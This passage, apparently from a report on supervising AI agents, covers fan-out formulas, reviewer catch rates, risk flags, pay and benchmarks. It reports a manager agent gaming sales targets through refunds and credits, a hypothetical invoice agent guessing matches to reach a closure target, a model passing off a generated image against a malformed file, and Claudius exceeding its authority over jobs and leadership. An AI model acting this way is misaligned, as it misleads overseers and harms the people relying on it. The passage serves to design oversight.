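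Three other measures are more useful: how many decisions an agent makes per hour, how many of its actions are irreversible, and how many minutes of human attention it needs. The table shows these measures for the invoice agent and two other invented agents.

| | Invoice agent | Meeting-room agent | Debt-collection agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions per hour | 50 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
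| Actions per day that are hard to undo | 400, once the clerk releases the payments | None | 6 final demands to customers |
| Attention needed per day | 1,200 minutes, at 3 minutes a draft | 5 minutes | 90 minutes, at 15 minutes a letter |

Minutes of attention are the best basis for a limit, because a company can add them up across very different agents and compare the total with a person's working day. The other two measures help to decide how many minutes an agent needs and when it should get them. For example, a supervisor can look over the meeting-room agent's bookings on Friday and correct the occasional mistake, but she has to read a final demand for payment before it goes to the customer.

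### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have studied this problem since the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as an estimate of how many robots a person can effectively operate at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she needs to bring it back up. With agents in place of robots, the formula is:

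agents per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain why the number of robots one operator can handle equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on a robot each time she attends to it. While the first robot works alone, she can attend to as many others as there are interaction times in its neglect time. The added one counts the first robot.

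Suppose an agent that chases missing purchase orders can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of someone's attention. The formula gives 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or 5 agents. The supervisor spends the first 5 minutes on one agent, the next 5 on another, and so on. She finishes with the fifth at minute 25, just as the first needs her again.

Five agents also take up 100% of her time, leaving her no breaks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, she could supervise at most three agents.

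The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on the standard of work the company accepts. A higher standard shortens neglect time, because the agent falls below it sooner. A company can therefore raise its human-agent ratio just by accepting worse work, so anyone who reports a high ratio should also report the error rate.

#### Agents that differ from one another

The formula assumes that all the agents are alike and that none depends on another. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues suggest instead checking whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others.

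Suppose the supervisor has three agents. The one that chases purchase orders runs for 20 minutes, then needs 5 minutes of her attention. The one that compiles reports runs for an hour, then needs 10 minutes, and the one that answers suppliers' emails runs for 8 minutes, then needs 2. She can't reliably manage all three, although the original formula, given their average times, suggests she could manage six. Together they occupy her for little more than half her time, but the first two can need her for 15 minutes in a row, and the email agent runs for only 8 minutes before it needs her. She could interrupt her work on the report, but then she has to remember where she was when she returns to it.

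In an office, the agent that can wait least may limit how many agents one person can supervise. Giving the email agent to someone else would help more than removing the report agent, even though the report agent needs more attention each time the supervisor checks it.

### Allowing for waiting time

The original formula treats the supervisor as someone who notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

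agents per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agents that chase purchase orders wait an average of 3 minutes for attention, the formula gives 20 ÷ (5 + 3) + 1, or 3.5. Rounded down, the limit falls from five agents to three.

An agent may wait because its supervisor is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four military drones, using planning software with one of four levels of automation. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. In the busier sessions, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of all waiting.

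When the researchers put the waiting times from those sessions into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36% to 67%. Cuts of that size would reduce five agents to three or to one. The drop was smallest with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A finance department could similarly release each payment unless the clerk objects. That would save her time, but the drone results suggest she would still miss problems.

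More help from the software was not always better. People using a version that highlighted busy periods and recommended schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard that keeps suggesting small improvements to an agent's settings could distract its supervisor in a similar way.

The study is small, with three people using each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from it. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't find the number at which operators failed, and the 36% and 67% are changes in what the formula predicts. The formula gives an upper limit on how many agents to assign and shouldn't be used as a target.

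#### Measuring the inputs

A company that wants to use the formula has to find its own numbers, which is harder than it looks. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a goal and timing how long it made progress alone. The result was consistently too high, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or distrusted the robot and gave it shorter tasks. Olsen and Wood then switched to timing how long robots actually worked between instructions.

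A vendor's claim that its agent can run unattended for two hours has the same weakness as that first measurement. How often the supervisor checks the agent is better evidence. If she checks every 15 minutes because she once found its work had gone wrong after 30, 15 minutes is the figure to use until she has reason to trust the agent for longer.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Choosing and remembering take longer as the number of robots grows. Suppose each extra agent adds half a minute to every interaction. With five purchase-order agents, each interaction would take 7 minutes instead of 5, and the formula would give a limit of only 3.9 agents, even with no waiting. With four agents, each interaction would take 6.5 minutes and the limit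 would be 4.1, so four is the most she could handle.

Better agents don't automatically let one person supervise more of them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run longer only because its operator spent longer preparing its instructions. An office agent that works alone all afternoon has a long neglect time, but if it returns a 60-page analysis, somebody has to read it.

Robots are also easier to supervise in that their failures are easier to notice. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example visibly stops when it meets a tree. An invoice agent that misreads a bank account keeps processing 50 invoices an hour, and a supervisor who waits for a sign of trouble may not learn of the error until a supplier complains.

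### How many errors one reviewer can stop

Fan-out applies to someone who has to correct agents when they go off course. The invoice clerk instead reads what the agent produces, and new drafts arrive whether or not she has finished the last one.

Suppose the supervisor has 360 minutes a day to review invoices, since nobody reviews them for a full eight hours. A proper check takes 3 minutes, because she has to compare the invoice with the order and the bank details with the supplier's file. She can therefore check 120 of the day's 400 drafts. If she picks them at random, they will contain on average 2.4 of the 8 faulty ones. If she catches 60% of the errors she sees, she stops about 1.4 a day. The other 6.6 go out if the company releases the drafts she hasn't read.

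The 60% is a high estimate. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors. At that rate, the clerk would stop only one bad payment a day.

Now suppose the company is pleased with its invoice agent and gives her two more like it, each with its own 400 invoices. She receives 1,200 drafts, 24 of them faulty. She still has 360 minutes, checks 120 drafts and stops 1.4 bad payments. The calculation is:

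errors stopped = drafts checked × error rate × share of errors caught = 120 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.44

Tripling the number of agents one person supervises, from one to three, leaves her output unchanged but raises the number of bad payments that go out from 6.6 to 22.6 a day. Her manager may not notice, because the org chart shows one person supervising three agents, which looks like an increase in productivity.

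Other changes would do more for the company than adjusting the ratio, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Faulty drafts per day | Stopped | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one reviewer | 8 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Three agents, one reviewer | 24 | 1.4 | 22.6 |
| One agent, two reviewers | 8 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| One agent, one reviewer who needs 1 minute a draft | 8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| One agent with a 1% error rate, one reviewer | 4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

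Halving the agent's error rate works best, even though the clerk then stops fewer errors. A company that judged her by the number she caught would conclude that she had got worse. Cutting the review to a minute works almost as well, provided she still catches 60%. A screen that highlights the differences between the documents might make that possible. Olsen and Goodrich similarly concluded that the main task in designing robot controls is to reduce the effort of each interaction.

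She could also try to look at every draft. With 360 minutes for 400 drafts, she has 54 seconds for each, or 18 seconds if she supervises three agents. Whether this beats checking 120 drafts properly depends on how quickly she can spot errors, which the company would have to find out by timing her. If her chance of catching an error rises in proportion to the time she spends, both methods catch the same number. Skimming is better if a glance is enough to spot a changed account number, but it achieves almost nothing if she needs a minute just to find the right order.

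#### When the company insists on a full check

A cautious company might require a clerk to read every payment before it goes out. If an agent prepares 400 payments a day and the clerk can read only 120, the other 280 join a backlog. Adding agents only makes the backlog grow faster. Robotics researchers call this a plateau, the point at which another robot no longer gets more work done because the operator has no attention to spare for it.

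Checking all 400 drafts from one agent would take 1,200 minutes a day, or the time of three and a third clerks. The sensible ratio for this task is therefore ten people to three agents, although most people who hear the phrase "agent boss" picture more agents than people. Even then the clerks would catch only 60% of the errors, so 3.2 bad payments per agent would still go out each day.

An agent with four reviewers still saves a lot of money. If a clerk needs 10 minutes to process an invoice by hand, 400 invoices would occupy eleven people. Budgeting for one reviewer would save much more, but most payments would then go out unread. The finance director should decide openly whether to accept that before she approves the budget.

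The same company could have one person supervise five agents that chase purchase orders. Slight errors in those agents' emails matter little, and a person needs to step in only when an agent gets stuck. A single company-wide ratio of agents to supervisors would not suit both teams.

### What studies of overload measured

The best-known evidence that people have trouble keeping up with AI comes from the BCG team behind the org-chart experiment. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who use AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog. The researchers found the risk highest among people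 who used several tools or oversaw several agents, many of them enthusiasts whom colleagues saw as high performers.

*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey in which respondents reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, but lower productivity with four or more. Those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

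The survey counted tools, not agents, so it doesn't show that nobody should supervise more than three agents. A person may use four tools without having a single agent, or run ten agents inside one tool. In Rogelberg's example, reading and interpreting text from a chatbot needs more oversight than an agent that completes administrative tasks. If that is right, handing work to an agent could reduce the strain.

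The design also can't separate cause from effect. Respondents answered only once, so people with four or more tools may already have had more chaotic jobs. They also judged their own productivity, and people who feel overwhelmed may underrate what they got done. The question about brain fry described the fatigue as caused by AI and asked whether respondents had ever experienced it, so a single episode could count. Among workers who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others, but a miserable job could explain both the fatigue and the wish to leave.

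ITPro reports rates of 26% for marketing, 18% for software development and about 9% for managers and leaders. The rate for managers may be lower because they are better at delegating, as Microsoft suggests in its 2025 report, or because their staff read more of the AI output for them. If the second explanation is right, the people who decide how many agents a team should run are the least likely to feel the effects.

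Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers found that AI tools increased people's workloads and blurred the line between work and the rest of life, which led to burnout. Following one firm for months gives stronger evidence than a one-time survey, but this study doesn't provide a limit on how many agents one person can supervise either. The researchers recommend doing AI work in set blocks of the day. That would suit supervising the agent that compiles reports, which can wait an hour, but not the one that answers suppliers' emails.

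#### Two or three at a time

Practitioners have begun to set limits from experience. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises companies on the future of work, has heard people say that engineers should use ten agents at once, but he runs no more than two or three, according to a 2026 *Financial Times* column that also appeared in *The Irish Times*. Rogelberg reports that Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer and founder of Cua AI, thinks people end up with half-finished projects and scattered attention because AI makes new work so easy to start.

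These are two people's experiences, but the fan-out formula helps to interpret Elliott's limit. If someone can manage three agents, ignoring waiting time, each agent runs alone for twice as long as it needs attention. To manage ten, that person would need agents that run alone for nine times as long as they need attention. An agent that takes 5 minutes to put right would then have to work for 45 minutes without going wrong. Ten agents may be reasonable for tasks like that, but far too many for tasks where each agent needs an answer every 10 minutes. Elliott's limit is probably sound advice for demanding work with agents that ask a lot of questions, but it has little bearing on how many invoice agents a finance department can run.

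The hypothetical company could start with two purchase-order agents per person and add another only if the agents' error rate and their wait for attention have not risen. It should also decide in advance what would make it remove an agent, because a supervisor who is losing track may be the last to notice.

### Whether managing agents should count towards pay

Many employers set managers' grade and pay partly by how many people report to them. HR executives and specialists told a *Financial Times* columnist that some organizations are already arguing about what happens when agents replace those people.

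Kit Krugman, chief people officer at Altana, a supply-chain software company with nearly 300 employees, thinks employers will have to rethink how they pay people. She said one could argue that if everyone in a company manages agents, everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid accordingly. Microsoft's 2025 report offers some support for this. In it, Microsoft claims that at the most advanced companies even entry-level employees are managers from their first day. It presents this as good for their careers but doesn't mention how it should affect their salaries.

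The case for paying more is strongest where a person takes on real responsibility, as the head of accounts payable does when she sponsors the invoice agent. If the company expects her to accept that responsibility willingly, it should expect to pay her for it. Supervising agents is also demanding in some ways that supervising people isn't, because agents run without breaks and, as the columnist notes, tend to fail without the error messages that other software displays.

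On the other hand, managing agents avoids much of what makes managing people hard, such as settling disputes or telling someone they haven't been promoted. Krugman herself observed that humans are more volatile than agents, "at least so far". If every employee manages agents, doing so can't justify a higher grade for only some employees, although it might justify giving everyone a share of the company's savings.

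Even if higher pay is justified, basing it on the number of agents would be a mistake, because it would give a manager a reason to create more agents and not retire any. She might create twenty in an afternoon, or split one into five, whereas hiring twenty people would require a budget and an approval for each. Paying her a share of the savings would encourage her to cut review instead, since the quickest way to save money on the invoice agent is to give its drafts to fewer reviewers.

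Everyone the columnist spoke to thought that managers who halved their human headcount and deployed several dozen agents would keep their pay, partly because they would have saved the company so much. This finding comes from a week of conversations and covers only people who are already managers. It leaves out the clerk, who has no direct reports and may now be the only person reading the work of three agents. A pay scale based on what people are responsible for, such as the value of the payments they release and how hard a mistake is to reverse, would recognize her work as well as her manager's.

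## Checking an agent's work and judging its performance

Managers use staff appraisals to assess how well people work, set pay, reward good work, deter bad work and help people improve. BNY also holds performance reviews for its digital employees, but only some of these purposes apply to software.

Gathering information is the part of performance review that carries over best from people to agents. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, on which invoices, and what each correct payment costs. It can measure some of this more exactly than it could for a clerk, because it can run the same 500 invoices through the agent twice.

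Rewards and deterrents do not apply to an agent, since it has no salary to raise and no career to protect. A threat typed into its instructions might change its output, but only as a badly worded instruction. Development is still possible but takes a different form. A clerk who learns that she misread a credit note will read the next one differently, whereas an agent without a memory will repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes. If its developer has given it a memory, somebody has to check what it stores.

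The company can rewrite the agent's instructions, narrow its access, switch it to a different model or withdraw it. If the agent misreads credit notes, new instructions may be enough. If it has altered supplier records it had no reason to touch, the company should remove its permission to edit them, because an instruction to leave them alone doesn't stop the agent from changing them. Errors with no pattern suggest a problem with the model, so switching to a different one may help. If checking and correcting the agent's work costs more than doing the work by hand, the company should withdraw the agent.

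In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a "performance review" of Claudius, a Claude-based agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and its partner, Andon Labs, then re-engineered the agent, giving it newer models, new instructions, a customer database and a view of what it had paid for each item in stock.

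A company can still use deterrence, but on the people responsible for an agent rather than on the agent itself. It can ask the head of accounts payable in her appraisal when she last had the agent tested, and it can tie a vendor's fee to the agent's error rate.

### Meeting the target while the work gets worse

Giving an invoice agent the obvious target, a higher share of invoices closed, can lead it to make more errors. Suppose that on top of the usual 400 invoices, another 20 arrive each day with no matching order, and the agent passes them to a person. It closes 400 of 420, or 95%. A manager then instructs it to close 99%. The agent can now pass on only 4, so it matches the other 16 to whichever order looks closest. If half of those matches are wrong, the number of faulty drafts doubles from 8 to 16 a day, while the closure rate in the monthly report rises to 99%.

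Something like this happened when Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Both give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of the manager.

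Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The prices it quoted were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic. The company changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, a procedure changes how an agent handles the next order, whereas an agent given a sales target has to choose its own methods and may choose ones the manager wouldn't like.

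The company needs to judge the invoice agent on a measure that falls when the agent guesses. It could have someone reopen a sample of closed invoices and count the correct payments, and report the closing rate only alongside that figure. It should also investigate any sudden fall in the number of invoices the agent passes to people.

### The checks, in order

#### Before the agent starts

The finance team can start with old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, and should agree on a pass mark before anyone sees the results. The test needs more invoices than most people would guess. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting 150 invoices in a row right, so a perfect score on 150 can't rule out that the agent's error rate is as high as the company's current 2%.

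No test set covers everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, and that most companies can't afford to test many-step behaviour thoroughly. Claudius nearly made a mistake that it is hard to imagine anyone having tested for. An engineer asked it for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and it was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

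#### Before an action that nobody can undo

The agent should have to wait for a person's approval before taking these actions. In accounts payable, they include releasing money and, less obviously, changing a supplier's bank details, since every later payment will go to the new account. The company should enforce this through the agent's permissions. Anthropic did so with Claudius, which couldn't make payments and needed a human to buy stock.

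Most organizations already rely heavily on people to check agents' work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Approval is a weak check when it comes from a clerk who has little attention to give the work.

#### After the work is finished

Someone other than the clerk should work through a sample of paid invoices again from the original documents. This is the only check that measures the errors both the agent and the clerk missed. It comes too late to stop those payments, so it helps only if the company makes changes in response.

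#### When the agent does something unusual

Samples can miss a rare but expensive action, so the company also needs alerts. Useful triggers for the invoice agent would be a first payment to a new account, an amount three times the supplier's usual bill, or an attempt to open a system the agent has never used. People will soon ignore an alert that goes off forty times a day, so it is better to start with a few triggers and add more later.

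#### After every change

Changing an agent's model, tools or instructions makes its earlier test results out of date. The company should run the old test invoices through both versions and read every case where the answers differ. This takes less time than grading the whole set again, and it finds invoices that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even if the average score hasn't changed. The old test will not reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the sponsor should add each newly discovered type of error to it.

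### Errors that every copy shares

Companies have long reviewed a few of each clerk's invoices and assumed that the rest are similar. This sampling works tolerably because clerks make different mistakes, but copies of an agent share the same model and instructions, so they tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of invoice.

Suppose credit notes make up 4 of the 400 documents a day, and a model update makes the agent get them all wrong. A supervisor who reopens 20 finished items at random each day will see no credit notes on about four days in five, and on those days her sample will look normal. If twenty clerks had shared the work, some would have handled the credit notes correctly and one would probably have asked about them.

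She would do better to sample by type each day, checking at least one credit note, one foreign invoice, one new supplier and one recent change of bank details, plus a few items at random to cover types nobody thought of. Shared errors are easier to trace, because once she finds one faulty credit note, she can check every other credit note since the update and expect the same fault. One clerk's mistake is weak evidence of errors in other clerks' work.

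A second agent may share the first one's blind spots. Seymour Cash also missed the problem with the onion contract, and Anthropic attributes such overlaps to the agents' shared underlying model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The two results measure different things. A panel that votes gains little when its members make the same mistakes, whereas Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it. Combining reports this way also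 combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. For the invoice agent, a checker built on another company's model would probably catch more errors than a second copy of the agent would, but the clerk would have to look at everything either one reported.

An AI checker also needs enough chances to look things up. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewer checked drafts against companies' financial statements, one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level was tested on 25 faulty drafts.

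The company also has to retest its checker. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark in which human judges assess how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the developers' attempt to replace these judges with an AI agent, which they tuned until its pass rate for older models matched the human one, at about 3%. The AI judge then passed 17.9% and 18.8% of projects from two newer AI models, where humans had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. One of these models had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the fake. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use such a checker to compare two versions of an agent, but not to decide whether either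 is good enough.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

People are not reliable checkers either. Managers in the org-chart experiment missed most of the errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which reviewers of scientific papers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent experiment on agents. Each of its 36 participants wrote six short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

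Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of their misses. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so companies that want good reviewers should look for people who know invoices.

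The clerk needs to look for silent defects, because an invoice that fails an automatic check never reaches her as an ordinary draft. She should also distrust her own sense of how the work is going. Microsoft reports that 86% of the AI users it surveyed treat AI output as a starting point and "stay responsible for the thinking", but most of the participants who missed defects would probably have said the same.

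Catching one mistake may sharpen attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and a previous visible failure made no difference across the whole experiment, so this is weak evidence at most. The catch rate rose more clearly between the two halves of the session, from 28% to 51%. Seeing the results of their first three programs between the halves may have helped participants, but practice could also explain the improvement.

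A better interface may not solve the problem of checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants working with the agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

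The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The invoice clerk should therefore see the supplier's documents first, and the agent's account of its steps only if she asks for it.

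Effort matters as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already liked AI. If the clerk can approve a draft with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, she has an incentive to approve it even when it is wrong.

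None of these people were checking invoices, and few were doing their real jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study what people do at work. Errors are also far more common in the laboratory, where they are planted, than in an accounts department. The clerk sees one faulty draft in fifty, which is unlikely to make her more alert.

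The company can measure the clerk's catch rate by planting errors. If it slips five false drafts into her queue each day, reviewing them will take 15 of her 360 minutes, and after 20 working days the company will know her catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The payment system has to block the false drafts if she approves them. She should know the test is running and see afterwards which ones she missed. If the company uses the results to discipline her, she will learn to recognize the false drafts instead of the real errors.

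### Sorting the drafts by risk

The clerk checks 120 random drafts a day and catches 60% of the errors in them, so she stops 1.4 errors out of 8. She could stop more by checking the drafts most likely to contain errors.

Suppose the agent flags 10% of its drafts as doubtful, and these 40 contain half of the errors. The clerk checks all 40 and spends the rest of her time on 80 of the 360 others:

errors stopped = (4 + 80/360 × 4) × 0.6 = 2.9

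That is twice as many as before in the same hours, the same gain as hiring a second reviewer. The number would still double, from 1.0 to 2.0, if she caught only 40% of the errors in both piles instead of 60%.

The result depends on how well the flags identify drafts with errors. If the flags are uninformative, the 40 flagged drafts contain just 10% of the errors, like any other 40.

| Drafts the clerk checks | Share of errors in the flagged drafts | Errors stopped per day |
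|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | No flags | 1.4 |
| 40 flagged and 80 others | 50% | 2.9 |
| 40 flagged and 80 others | 10% (uninformative) | 1.4 |
| 40 flagged and 80 others | None | 1.1 |
| 40 flagged only | 50% | 2.4 |
| 40 flagged only | 10% (uninformative) | 0.5 |

Uninformative flags neither help nor harm as long as the clerk checks the unflagged drafts as carefully as the flagged ones. The danger is that she checks only the flagged drafts, because the flags seem to show where the errors are. The company would then save two thirds of her time but, if the flags were uninformative, stop only one bad payment every two days.

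The reviewer may also keep checking unflagged drafts but read them less carefully. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes accepting wrong output from failing to notice a problem that the AI missed, and the absence of a flag makes the second mistake more likely. If flagged drafts are no more likely to contain errors than unflagged ones, and her catch rate on unflagged drafts falls from 60% to 30%, she catches 1.0 error a day, fewer than she would with no flags.

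The 80 other drafts also let the company test the flags. After 20 days, the clerk will have found about 48 errors in 800 flagged drafts and 11 in 1,600 others if the flags are good, or about 10 and 19 if they are uninformative. A month is enough to tell which is the case, and the company should repeat the comparison after each change of model.

The nearest thing to a trial of this method is a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), which modelled staff rechecking US food assistance claims before payment. One approach ranked claims by a statistical estimate of risk, and reviewers then searched each claim for a mistake. Another added AI flags that pointed to a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. Reviewers checked the flagged claims first, in order of risk, and then the unflagged ones. Under the main assumptions,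 ranking alone cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a flag takes 5 minutes to check, is right 80% of the time, and leads to a correction in 80% of those cases, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Under the same assumptions, searching one part of a claim takes 10 minutes and finds half of the errors, so even if one part in five contained an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage persisted when the assumptions were varied widely, but also calls the AI's ability to find these errors largely unproven. The invoice agent's flags are much less reliable, since only one in ten is right.

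Flags also can't identify information that is missing from the documents. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI never detects income from a job the applicant didn't mention, and in Litvak's test all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. An invoice for chairs that never arrived will match its order perfectly, so someone in the warehouse has to report that the chairs are missing.

How well an agent flags its own doubtful work may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 400 invoices, that would mean 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second, so the clerk, who has time for 120, could keep up only with the second. Models also differ a good deal in a related skill, noticing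 missing information and asking about it. On Scale Labs' benchmark for this skill, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in October 2026 with a score of about 80, against about 65 for GPT-6 Astra.

Sorting also helps to decide when to stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* compares the time a check takes with the loss from an error that escapes. For the clerk, a 3-minute check is worthwhile if the loss from a bad payment is equivalent to more than 3 minutes of her time divided by the chance that the check stops one. That threshold is 50 minutes for flagged drafts and 450 for the others. If a misdirected payment takes two hours of phone calls to recover, she should check every flagged draft and only enough of the others to keep testing the flags. If the money often can't be recovered, nearly every draft is worth checking and the company needs more clerks.

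### Doing tasks and holding a job

A company that calls its agent an "accounts payable associate" implies that the agent can do an associate's whole job, which is a much stronger claim than saying it makes few errors on invoices.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to testing this at scale. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, each with the original brief, the files and the freelancer's own result. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

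*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent's work passed in 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In October 2026 Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. Some of the rise comes from a better set-up, as the July tests gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software, a larger budget and a critic agent that sent work back for revision. Employers can give agents the same aids, so the higher figures are probably more relevant.

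Agents still fail about four projects in five, but at this pace the failure rate will soon be lower. The benchmark also leans towards design, video and 3D models, so it is a poor guide to how agents perform in finance. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 17.9% of these projects but scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 tasks from professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks but scored 77.4% overall. The gap suggests that many of its failed attempts were mostly right, which makes them hard for a reviewer to catch.

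Managers also cannot assume that short tasks are safe. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as tasks took humans longer to complete.

Even a perfect score would leave a large part of most jobs untested, because the index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or takes months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

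Project Vend tests some of what the benchmarks omit, because a shopkeeper deals with the same customers week after week. In its first phase, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, lost money. In the second, on Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, loss-making weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London. But the agents still needed a great deal of human help, and not only with physical tasks such as carrying boxes. Claudius had no authority to hire, but it offered an employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After one employee made an unsupported claim about a vote, it also announced that another, called Mihir, was the new chief executive. However, these models are now well over a year old, and Anthropic's staff were trying to trick them.

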